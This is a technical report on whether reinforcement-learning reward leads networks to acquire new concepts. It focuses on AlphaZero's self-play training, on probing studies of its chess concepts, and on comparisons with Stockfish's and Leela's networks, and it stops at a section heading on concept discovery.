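# Whether reward makes reinforcement learners acquire new concepts: AlphaZero and nine other cases

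## What reward gives a learner to work with

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go this way, without human games to copy. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that its neural network started from random numbers, reached superhuman play within 24 hours and beat a world-champion program in each game. Nobody gave the network any chess ideas beyond the rules, yet researchers who later examined its internals found many of the ideas that human players use.

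One view is that enough optimization for any goal will produce whatever concepts help achieve it. Another is that a system acquires new concepts only when the goal's feedback often separates better behaviour from worse and the network is able to learn the target. The two views agree about chess, but they differ about goals where success is very rare or where the property that decides success is hard for a network to compute.

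Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, come closest to the any-goal answer. They hypothesize that intelligence and its associated abilities arise in the service of maximizing reward, and they expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities. Their imaginary kitchen robot is rewarded only for cleanliness, but to earn that reward it has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where things are and predict future mess from conversation. Their real examples include AlphaZero. They also qualify the hypothesis substantially. They write that learning from long or endless streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback, they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent needs, and they concede that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Part of the dispute is therefore about how widely these exceptions apply.

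In this report, a concept is a property of situations that a system represents internally and that can help it in its task. A simple example from chess is "the side to move still has both bishops". A system's ontology is the full set of its concepts. To look for concepts in a neural network, researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and fit a probe, a small model that predicts the concept from those numbers. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used probes that take a weighted sum of the 16,384 activations in one layer. If a probe gives the right answer on positions that weren't used to fit it, the layer represents the concept in a form that is easy to extract.

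A chess position already determines everything that can be computed from it, so a network cannot add information about the board. It can only make information that is implicit in the arrangement of pieces easier to read. Its ontology grows when training makes a useful property easy to read that was hard to read before.

### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero's network takes in a position $s$ and outputs a policy $\mathbf{p}$, which is a list of probabilities for the next move, and a value $v$, which estimates the final result. The network's parameters are random at the start, so both outputs are useless at first.

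The program then plays against itself, or self-play. Before every move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by running 800 simulations from the current position during training. Each simulation favours moves that have seldom been tried, have high probability under $\mathbf{p}$, and have led to high values so far. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network estimates its value, and the program averages that estimate into the running score of every move on the path. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the true score under the rules instead. After the search, the program converts the visit counts into new move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and samples its move from them.

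These search probabilities are usually much better than the network's own. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the difference for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. The search had five seconds a move in that test, longer than in training, so the gap during training was presumably smaller. This gap still explains how a network can learn from a search that uses its own estimates.

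When the game ends, the program scores the last position by the rules: $z = +1$ for a win, $0$ for a draw, $-1$ for a loss. It stores every position as a triple $(s, \boldsymbol{\pi}, z)$, with the sign of $z$ set from the point of view of the player to move. Gradient descent, which shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers a chosen error, then adjusts the network on batches of stored positions. The error, or loss, is

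$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. If the player to move goes on to win, a forecast of 0.2 gives a squared error of 0.64, and a forecast of −0.5 gives 2.25.

The middle term is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ matches $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Suppose the search splits its visits 70 to 30 between two moves. The cross-entropy is about 1.64 if the network gives those moves 10% and 90%, and about 0.61, the lowest value possible in this position, if it gives them 70% and 30%.

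The last term is the sum of the squares of the network's parameters, $\theta$, multiplied by a constant $c$. This regularisation keeps the parameters small to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits chance patterns in its training games and does worse on new games.

The adjusted network guides the next searches, which yield stronger games and better targets for the next adjustment. Training for chess took 44 million games and 700,000 adjustment steps of 4,096 positions each.

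### From one result to many targets

If White wins a game of 80 moves, counting White's and Black's separately, the rules give the program a single reward. The program stores all 80 positions and uses that reward to give each one a value target, which is $z = +1$ for the 40 positions with White to move and $z = -1$ for the 40 with Black to move. Each position also gets a move target, which consists of the search probabilities from its own 800 simulations, or 64,000 simulations over the game.

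Many of those value targets are misleading. If White had the worse position at move 30 but won because Black blundered at move 50, the position at move 30 still gets a target of +1. Training on many games reduces the effect of such errors, because the forecast with the smallest average squared error is the average result. If positions of some kind lead to 70% wins and 30% losses, gradient descent pulls the value output for them toward 0.4.

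A network can also learn concepts from reward when they help it predict results. Suppose some property of a position, such as an extra rook or an exposed king, shifts the average result. A network that computes the property can make smaller errors than one that doesn't. Gradient descent moves parameters toward smaller errors, so it can lead the network to compute the property even though the loss contains no term for rooks or kings.

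A game's 160 targets give the network more feedback than a single reward would, but they don't amount to 80 separate lessons, because neighbouring positions look alike and share one result. McGrath and colleagues therefore sampled at most 30 positions from a game on average. In 80% of their self-play games, they also let a side resign once its expected score fell to 5% or less, so some results depended on the network's own forecast rather than checkmate. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that independent results are scarce compared with search targets, which can slow the learning of the value output.

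What a network can learn from the reward also depends on its opponent. If the random network had played all its games against Stockfish, the champion chess program that AlphaZero later beat, it would have lost almost every game. Almost every position on its side would have been labeled −1, and a constant forecast of −1, made without looking at the board, would almost always have been right. When a network plays a copy of itself, each decisive game supplies both a win and a loss, whatever the network's level of skill. More generally, the variance of a reward with two possible values is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. The variance is greatest when success and failure are equally common and zero when either is certain. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives this relation for small groups of attempts by language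 models.

Draws reduce this advantage. The AlphaZero paper notes that they are common in high-level chess, and many experts believe that perfect play ends in one. If they are right, games between two perfect players would give the value output only zeros to predict. AlphaZero's training partly prevents this because the program samples many of its moves from the search probabilities and adds noise to the search, so weaker moves keep appearing in its games.

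### When every attempt scores the same

A plain policy gradient, the older and simpler method, has no search and no target for each position. The system makes $N$ attempts at the task, and training shifts the parameters in the direction

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (R_i - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau_i)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th attempt, $R_i$ is the total reward it earned (its return), and $P_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the probability that the current policy assigns to the choices in it. Moving the policy's parameters along the gradient of the logarithm makes the attempt more likely. The baseline $b$ is typically the average return of the batch, so attempts with above-average returns become more likely and those below average less likely. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, failed attempts contribute nothing to the update, as *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*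 (2025) points out. Subtracting the average lets them contribute.

The formula weights each attempt as a whole, so in the 80-move game it reinforces all 40 of the winner's moves equally, including the blunders. The learner can separate good moves from bad only after chance has spread them over many games.

If all the returns are equal, the average equals each of them, so every bracket is zero and $\hat{g} = 0$. The batch then gives training no direction to move in. This holds whether the attempts all succeeded or all failed, even if some failures came much closer than others.

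If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $K$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. *I-SDPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, calculates that a group of 16 attempts all fail 18.5% of the time when the success rate is 10%, and 0.33% of the time when it is 30%. If the success rate is one in a million, a batch of 100,000 attempts all fail about 90% of the time, since $(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.905$, and it takes about 693,000 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. When a success does occur, training reinforces everything the system did on that attempt, including actions that didn't contribute to the success. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) observes that if the chance of success is exactly zero, no amount of sampling produces a signal.

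Equal returns are common in practice, even where success is far from rare. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained language models on mathematics problems with a method that samples several answers to each question and uses their average score as the baseline. In 28–45% of training batches, the scores were all the same, so there was no update. Across 245 training runs, how often this happened early in training accounted for 62% of the variance in final accuracy. This is a correlation, and hard problems probably contribute to both equal scores and low accuracy, but it is consistent with the formula.

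Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, directly compared the plain policy gradient with learning from search. They independently developed a training loop much like AlphaZero's and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. They trained the same starting network further, either by policy gradient or on the moves of a tree search, with identical architectures and no value output in either case. Over five runs, the search-trained networks improved steadily and reached stronger play faster. The starting network could already play, so the experiment does not test the rare-success problem. It does suggest that a network learns more from a target for each position than from the result of the whole game.

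Another of their experiments shows how much a target's content matters when its frequency stays fixed. They trained one network to predict the single move that the search chose and a second to match the search's full distribution over moves. Their error rates in predicting the chosen move were similar, at 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second network played about 50 Elo points stronger. The full distribution also shows which moves were nearly as good, so training can focus on the decisions that matter.

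### Three properties inside "dense"

People often call feedback dense or sparse as if that were one scale. At least three different properties hide in the word.

The frequency of reward is its most visible property, but frequency alone does little to determine whether a system can learn. AlphaZero learns from one reward every 80 moves. A system that received +1 every second regardless of its behaviour would be rewarded very often but could learn nothing from it.

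The formulas above depend on how often outcomes differ between better and worse behaviour. In the mathematics training of He and colleagues, an automatic checker scored every answer accurately, but the training method could not use the scores in a group when they were all the same. From here on, "dense feedback" means a training signal that often differs between better and worse behaviour, so that updates have a direction. It does not require a reward at every step.

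The third property, learnability, depends on the network as well as the feedback. A target is learnable if gradient descent can reach it with the given network, the given inputs and a feasible amount of data. The AlphaGo Zero paper shows that learnability can vary while the feedback stays constant. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games with the same loss. Replacing an older convolutional design with a residual one (in which each block of layers adds its output to its input) raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. They attributed part of this second gain to computational efficiency, but more of it to the double objective, which pushed the network toward a common representation that serves both purposes. This suggests that a network may be more likely to learn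 a concept that is useful for both objectives, since training on either one would encourage it.

The game also affects what a network can learn. Go suits convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter everywhere on the board, because its rules are the same everywhere and concern adjacent points. In chess, pawns move differently from their starting rank and queens can capture from across the board, and the AlphaZero paper calls chess arguably a worse fit. AlphaZero mastered chess anyway, so a poor fit does not always prevent learning. It can be a much bigger obstacle in games where the winner depends on parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even, because parity can flip when any single item changes.

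Self-play chess produces both wins and losses, and its target turned out to be largely learnable. Both answers therefore predict AlphaZero's success there, so it cannot show which is right. The cases that can help distinguish them are those where rewards are too often the same, or where wins and losses are plentiful but the network still cannot learn the rule behind them.

### Where AlphaZero's goal sits

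AlphaZero's goal of winning at chess is specified outside the network, in a program that encodes the rules exactly. According to Silver and colleagues, this program works out the position after each move, determines when a game is over and scores simulations that reach the end. Only the scoring code specifies that checkmate is worth +1 to the side that delivers it. The network receives positions and targets. It has to output numbers close to the targets, which it can do without internally representing anything as its goal.

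The search uses both the rules program and the network. With unlimited simulations, it would follow every line to a finished game, where the rules program gives the true score, and the network's errors would no longer matter. But with 800 simulations a move, it stops most lines in the middle of a game well before the end and uses the network's estimate to score them. The complete system therefore plays for the score that the rules program defines, as well as its estimates allow, while the network by itself predicts results and suggests moves.

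If that code instead gave +1 to the checkmated side, the same random network, trained in the same loop with the same loss function, could learn to get checkmated. It would probably still need to represent danger to a king, because that property would still predict the score, with the sign reversed. A probe that finds such a concept has therefore found something useful for predicting results, but not the goal itself. In AlphaZero's case, no probe had to find the goal, because the designers could write the test for a finished game in code before training began.

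## AlphaZero in chess: human concepts that appear during self-play

Researchers had found human-like concepts inside neural networks before anyone looked for them in AlphaZero. Some image classifiers have single units that respond to snow or mountain tops, and some language models represent the grammar of the sentences they process. Those networks had learned from human material, such as labelled photographs or written text, so the concepts might have come from the data. McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, chose AlphaZero because it had never seen a human game. They probed the network without its tree search, so any concept they found had to be in the network itself.

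### The probes and their controls

McGrath and colleagues trained a new AlphaZero network for a million steps, somewhat longer than the original run, and examined checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from its random starting state to the end of training. The network has 20 residual blocks, which they count as layers. Each layer outputs 256 numbers for every square of the board, and the last layer feeds both the policy and value outputs.

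For this study, a concept is any function that turns a position into a number. If $\mathbf{z}^0$ is the network's input, the concept of having both bishops is

$$c(\mathbf{z}^0) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the side to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, an older version of that chess engine, which judges positions with hand-written formulas. These include scores for material (the value of the pieces), mobility (how many squares the pieces attack), king safety, threats and space, and a total that combines them all. The researchers programmed another 116 concepts themselves. Some are tactical, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once. Many describe pawns, such as how many have no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file.

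The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. Each probe used up to 100,000 positions for fitting and a separate 30,000 for scoring. Positions from self-play games change as AlphaZero improves, so if the probes had used them, a rising score might have reflected easier positions instead of a better network.

The probe for layer $d$ is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, $\mathbf{z}^d$:

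$$g(\mathbf{z}^d) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^d + b$$

For a yes-or-no concept, the probe also passes this sum through the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which gives a value between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(g(\mathbf{z}^d_n) - c(\mathbf{z}^0_n)\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\|\mathbf{w}\|_1 + |b|\right)$$

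The first term is the average squared error over $N$ positions. The second is the sum of the weights' absolute values, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. This penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only a small part of the layer. McGrath and colleagues kept the probes simple because a more powerful one could learn to compute the concept itself, and its success would be poor evidence about AlphaZero.

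They scored each probe on new positions with the coefficient of determination:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \left(c(\mathbf{z}^0_m) - g(\mathbf{z}^d_m)\right)^2}{\sum_m \left(c(\mathbf{z}^0_m) - \bar{c}\right)^2}$$

A probe that always answers with the average value $\bar{c}$ scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 1. A score of 0.75 means the probe's squared errors add up to a quarter of those from always answering $\bar{c}$. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, measured on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

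To check whether the layers made concepts easier to read, they also fitted probes to the raw input. If a probe can already read a concept there, the network isn't what made it readable. They fitted further probes to random numbers in place of concept values, and these scored zero everywhere. No probe can predict fresh random numbers on new positions, so this control mainly checks that the probes don't overfit and that test positions haven't leaked into the fitting data. The raw input is a more demanding comparison. The untrained network at step 0 is another, because it spreads the input over more numbers, which could by itself make some concepts easier to read.

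### Concepts that became readable

Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score from any layer. Their $r^2$ began to climb substantially after 16,000 steps, exceeded 0.75 at the tenth layer by 64,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. McGrath and colleagues were surprised that $r^2$ was so high, because the total score combines all of Stockfish's other judgements.

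Scores for many concepts stayed low throughout the network until about 32,000 steps, or 3% of the training run. After that, they rose quickly from one early layer to the next and usually stayed flat beyond the tenth. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either select moves or compute something that isn't on their list of concepts.

The results were different for mate threats, positions in which the opponent could give checkmate on the next move if the side to move passed. Probes detected these threats with high accuracy, which kept rising through the later layers. Detecting such a threat requires considering the opponent's possible moves and their consequences, so McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search. The training loss could explain this, because it trains the policy output to match move probabilities that the search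 found by looking ahead.

Threats take several layers to compute partly because the network's filters combine only neighbouring squares. Information about a bishop on one side of the board therefore takes a few layers to reach the other. McGrath and colleagues saw this when they split the activations into recurring patterns without using their list of concepts. One pattern in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares. By the third layer, another pattern showed how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square.

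The probes' largest errors also had a pattern. Among the most extreme errors in predicting Stockfish's total score from the tenth layer of the final network, there were 12 positions where the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search automatically continues until an exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange and rely on the network's estimate, so the network has to take the capture into account. The probe had apparently picked up an evaluation that resembles Stockfish's total score but differs where AlphaZero's network has to account for something Stockfish's formula can ignore.

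In well-trained checkpoints, the scores for Stockfish's concepts of threats, material and imbalance (a bonus for certain combinations of pieces) peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. The network may use these concepts as intermediate steps and then discard them, or later layers may encode them in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum. Either way, testing only the last layer would have missed them.

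The researchers repeated the probing on a second training run with a different random start, and the results matched closely. Two runs with the same architecture and settings are a small sample, but they make it unlikely that the concepts appeared only because of one particular random start.

### In what sense the concepts are new

A network cannot add information about the board, and a theorem called the data processing inequality makes this precise. If a position $X$ determines the activations $Z_1$, and these determine the next layer's activations $Z_2$, then

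$$I(X; Z_1) \geq I(X; Z_2)$$

where $I$ measures how much information two quantities share.

A layer can, however, change how hard the information is to extract. McGrath and colleagues compare this to encryption. An encrypted image contains the same information as the original, but nobody can recognise what is in it. They make this idea precise with predictive V-information, which measures how much information a reader with limited abilities can extract. For a reader that can only take weighted sums, this quantity is proportional to the $r^2$ of the best weighted sum. A rise in $r^2$ during training therefore means that such a reader can extract more information about the concept. The sparse probes probably underestimate the amount, since the penalty on weights can keep them from finding the best sum.

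Stockfish's total score counts as an acquired concept by this standard, because a linear probe can read it well after training but badly before. The total value of one side's pieces does not count, because a probe could read it from the raw input at any time. The standard depends on the type of probe, though. A program that knows the rules could find every mate threat in the raw input by trying out the moves, so mate threats would not count as acquired if that program were the probe. A linear probe is still a reasonable choice, because each layer of the network starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can probably use easily whatever a linear probe can read easily from them.

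### Material first, king safety later

A readable concept may have no effect on the network's outputs. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from human concepts alone, using the model

$$\hat{v}(\mathbf{z}^0) = \tanh\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{c}(\mathbf{z}^0) + b\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}(\mathbf{z}^0)$ is a list of concept values for the position, and $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1, the same range as the network's value output. They fitted new weights at each checkpoint to see how each concept's importance changed.

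In the first version, the list contained only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 steps, the weights settled near the values that chess books usually teach. On a scale where a pawn is worth 1, these are 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. AlphaZero's designers had not supplied these values, so the network must have learned them from the results of its games.

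The other version used six of Stockfish's scores. At the start, none of their weights differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space became significant by 2,000 steps, and those for king safety, threats and mobility only after 8,000. These last three weights grew substantially from 32,000 steps on, about when probes began to read many of these concepts well. Imbalance never mattered much. The date for material depends on the criterion, and the researchers' earlier preprint puts the network's use of it at about 16,000 steps onward. The preprint also describes space as emerging late, so its early place in the order is doubtful. Material comes before king safety in both the preprint and the later paper.

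This order may arise because the feedback changes as the players improve. Between players who move almost at random, an exposed king often goes unpunished, so king safety predicts little about who will win. Extra pieces presumably help even a weak player. Once both sides can carry out an attack, king safety starts to affect the results, and representing it improves the network's predictions. But king safety is also harder to compute than material, which could also explain why it appears later, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

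The bishop pair suggests that a concept's difficulty is not the only factor in when it appears. A human can see at a glance whether a side has both bishops. But according to the review of the AlphaZero results in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the network represents this concept most clearly only very late in training, in the middle to late layers. Such a small advantage probably affects the results of few games until play is strong.

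Kramnik, who had not yet seen any of the other findings, described the same order after studying games between checkpoints. The checkpoint at 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one at 16,000, which he attributed to the weaker version misjudging material in complicated positions. The checkpoint at 64,000 steps beat the one at 32,000 in 79 games, drew 20 and lost one. He saw king safety as the main difference between these two, because the weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own.

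He also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play. McGrath and colleagues tested this with ten tactical and ten positional openings, playing 100 games from each. The 64,000-step checkpoint was 365 Elo points stronger than the 32,000-step one in the tactical openings and 343 points stronger in the positional ones. The 128,000-step checkpoint was stronger than the 64,000-step one by 152 points in the tactical openings and 123 in the positional ones. The differences between the two types of opening are in the direction he expected, but they are small, and the researchers call them circumstantial evidence.

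### Rapid changes in opening play

The network's openings changed at around 32,000 steps, as one would expect if it had acquired useful concepts at about that time. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy output gave roughly equal probability to all 20 possible first moves. The probabilities of the two most popular human choices, which advance the king's pawn (e4) or the queen's pawn (d4) by two squares, then rose within about 30,000 steps. For Black, four standard replies to e4 together had 20% of the probability at first, as expected if all 20 possible replies were equally likely, and 80% by 60,000 steps.

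The random games used at the start of training probably don't explain the delay. Training begins with a store of a million positions from these games, but McGrath and colleagues calculate that the network used it up within 250 steps. By step 25,000, the program had made 25 updates to the network that plays the games. The researchers expect the change to come earlier with more frequent updates and later with less frequent ones, so the number of steps is specific to their settings.

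AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while first moves in recorded human games became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits, where 20 equally likely moves give 4.32 bits. The variety in AlphaZero's policy fell from that figure to an average of 2.86. In human games it rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly all recorded games began with e4, to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century. The researchers don't know why the trends differ, but they point out that human records mostly preserve the games of relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner.

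Training runs also differed in the openings they favored. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, knight to f6 and pawn to a6, and many experts today consider them equally good. The final networks from four training runs gave the knight move probabilities of 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%, and the pawn move, in the same order, 89.2%, 2.0%, 4.6% and 85.8%.

When two moves lead to equally good results, the reward does not favour either. Each network still developed a strong preference for one, presumably because the search visits a move more often when the policy already favours it, so a small early lead grew. Concepts such as material do affect results, and the two runs that the researchers probed agreed on them. This suggests that different runs develop the same representations where the feedback distinguishes better from worse, and that other choices depend on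 chance.

### The pawn concepts that stayed unreadable

Probes scored poorly on some concepts at every layer and checkpoint, and a few scores stayed near zero throughout. A disproportionate number of these concepts concern pawns. One example is the number of a side's pawns on squares of the same colour as its only bishop. Chess players call a bishop "bad" when its own pawns block it.

These failures bear on whether a system's concepts grow to fit its goal. If pawn concepts don't help AlphaZero win, we would expect it not to learn them. If they would help and the network still didn't learn them, that would be evidence against the view that optimization produces whatever is useful. The network may also have learned them in a form that the probes couldn't detect.

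McGrath and colleagues favour the last explanation, at least in part. Boards usually contain more pawns than other pieces, and a probe needs nonzero weights for many squares to count them all, which the penalty discourages. They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical set of 64 activations, one per square, in which the activation at the queen's square is positive whenever the opponent could capture the queen. The activations contain all the information, but a sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss threats on other squares.

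Their data contain a clear case of this effect. Probes could read either side's total piece value from the raw input. The difference between the two totals became readable only after training, even though computing it takes only a subtraction. An unrestricted linear probe could have done that subtraction, so the low score on the raw input must come from the sparsity penalty, not from missing information.

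Experiments on Stockfish give some support to both explanations. Current versions of the engine evaluate positions with a small neural network. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, first tested linear probes on a separate network that compresses a position into 32 numbers and reconstructs it almost perfectly. As training went on, the linear probe got worse at detecting from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen. The numbers still contained that information, since the network could reconstruct the queen from them, and a small neural network used as a probe tracked it better. A linear probe can therefore miss a concept that is present. This is probably less of a problem in AlphaZero, whose layers have 16,384 activations and need to compress positions much less.

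They then measured how much certain concepts matter by retraining Stockfish's network six times, each time removing every position with a given property from the training data. Each resulting version played 9,000 games against a version trained on all the data.

| Property removed from training | Rating lost (Elo points) |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
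| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson made up the five-pawn property because they expected it to be useless. Removing it had no significant effect on playing strength, and it was the hardest of the six properties for probes to read in the regular network. Across all six, linear probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the rating loss from removal, which is moderate and based on very few cases. Bishop pairs and knight pairs had nearly the same probe accuracy, but removing the bishop-pair property lowered the rating about twice as much.

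This doesn't settle the question for AlphaZero's unreadable concepts, which are less arbitrary than five pawns on dark squares. Stockfish 8's formula penalises bishops when pawns stand on squares of the same colour, so its programmers evidently thought this property worth the computing time. Researchers could test the question directly by fitting stronger probes to AlphaZero's activations or retraining it without the relevant positions. Outside researchers can't probe the original network, because McGrath and colleagues consider it technically infeasible to share AlphaZero's code, weights or activations.

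### Confounds and the missing test of use

High scores can also mislead, because a probe may detect a different property that usually occurs with the intended one. Testing on new positions doesn't solve this if the two properties also occur together there. The errors on Stockfish's total score are probably an example, since the probe appeared to detect an evaluation that includes the chance to take a queen.

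No particular value of $r^2$ also marks the point at which a network begins to represent a concept. McGrath and colleagues give more weight to sharp rises during training than to any single value, but they describe this as an intuition. $r^2$ is especially hard to interpret for complex concepts. For example, Stockfish's threats score combines many threats, each weighted by how much Stockfish judges it to matter. A network could recognise all of these threats but get a low $r^2$ because it weighs them differently.

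The main limitation is that probing shows only a correlation between activations and concepts, not that the network uses the concepts to choose moves or predict results. The value regression doesn't show this either, because it relates the network's output to Stockfish's scores without examining the activations in between. In Pálsson and Björnsson's retraining experiment, probes detected the less important properties about as well in networks trained without any positions that had them. A probe can therefore detect a property even when the network had no opportunity to learn what it meant for the game.

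The usual remedy is an intervention that changes only the concept, but this is difficult in chess. Suppose a pinned queen stands between her king and an enemy rook that can capture her. If the experimenter moves the queen out of the rook's reach, the king is in check, so two concepts have changed. The experimenter can instead change the activations that seem to encode the concept, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this may push the network into states that never occur in play, where its outputs mean little. They ran no such tests, although other researchers have run them on networks for Hex and Sokoban and on the chess engine Leela Chess Zero.

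### Stockfish's network and Leela

Stockfish's network is a useful comparison because it learned from scores for individual positions rather than from a reward for winning. According to *Chess AI* (2021), it was trained to predict the engine's older hand-written evaluation after a search of moderate depth. This signal is dense, since every position has its own graded target and the network doesn't need to work out from wins and losses which positions were good.

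In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), Pálsson and Björnsson probed this network at its input and after its first hidden layer. All the concepts they tested were easier to read after that layer. The largest contrast was between "winnable", which adjusts the score in endgames that are hard to win, and space. Accuracy more than quadrupled for "winnable" and hardly changed for space. In a separate analysis of what drives the network's evaluations, "winnable" was the second most important of the hand-written concepts and space was among the least important. This fits the idea that training makes only useful properties readable. But the finding is less surprising than in AlphaZero's case, because the hand-written concepts are used to compute the target.

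King safety is the exception. Its probe scores were generally low, and the hand-written version contributed much less to the network's evaluations than to the old formula's. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions in which the two evaluations favoured opposite sides. They judged that the old formula often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen near the king, and that the network's evaluations were more realistic. They think the network has found a better way to assess king safety, with no clear counterpart in the human formula. They selected and judged these positions by hand, so the evidence is only suggestive. A low score could therefore mean that the network doesn't need the concept, that the probe is weak, or that the network has learned a better version of the concept.

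The same inspection suggested that the network recognises forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote without any search. Pálsson and Björnsson take this as evidence that look-ahead doesn't require a policy output. McGrath and colleagues had used the policy output to explain look-ahead in AlphaZero. The two accounts are compatible because Stockfish's targets also come from a search, so in both systems a network has to anticipate future moves to match its targets.

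Leela Chess Zero is closer to AlphaZero, because it also combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It is a transformer, like modern language models, and treats each square of the board much as they treat a word. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same Stockfish 8 concepts to Leela, but derives move probabilities from each layer and calculates how much those moves would change each concept's value on average. For example, a layer that assigns high probability to moves that make the king safer gets a high value for king safety. This method links concepts to the moves a layer would choose, which a probe on activations cannot do.

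*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) probes a transformer outside the AlphaZero family that has 270 million parameters and 18 layers and plays at grandmaster level. Here too, human concepts were easiest to read in the early layers and harder to read in the deeper ones. The probes did considerably worse on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, and the network also plays that variant poorly. Some of the chess concepts that looked general may therefore have depended on familiar openings.

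All of these probes need concepts that someone has defined in advance. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns that their unsupervised method found in AlphaZero's later layers, and their list of 209 concepts helped little. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, avoid such a list. They replace the parts of Leela's network with sparse approximations and examine what the active features respond to. In a detailed case study, they found tactical considerations that a person can recognise and check on the board. Features found this way need not match anything in a chess book. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches AlphaZero specifically for ideas that human players lack.

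## AlphaZero's chess ideas that grandmasters had to be taught

McGrath and colleagues' probes could find only concepts that someone had already listed, so there are two possible explanations for why AlphaZero's concepts look so human. Any strong player may need ideas such as material and king safety, in which case the network's concepts fit its goal. Or the network may contain many other concepts, and the researchers found the human ones because they tested for little else. If reward produces whatever concepts a goal requires, some of AlphaZero's should be unfamiliar even to the best human players.

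McGrath and colleagues ended their preprint by asking whether researchers could learn something beyond existing human knowledge. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) took up that question in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Five of the six researchers had worked on the earlier study. The team published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

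Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. In practice, a concept is a direction in one layer's activation space, given by a list of weights like those of a linear probe. A probe needs labels based on human chess knowledge, but they took their labels from AlphaZero's own search.

### A direction that separates chosen lines from rejected ones

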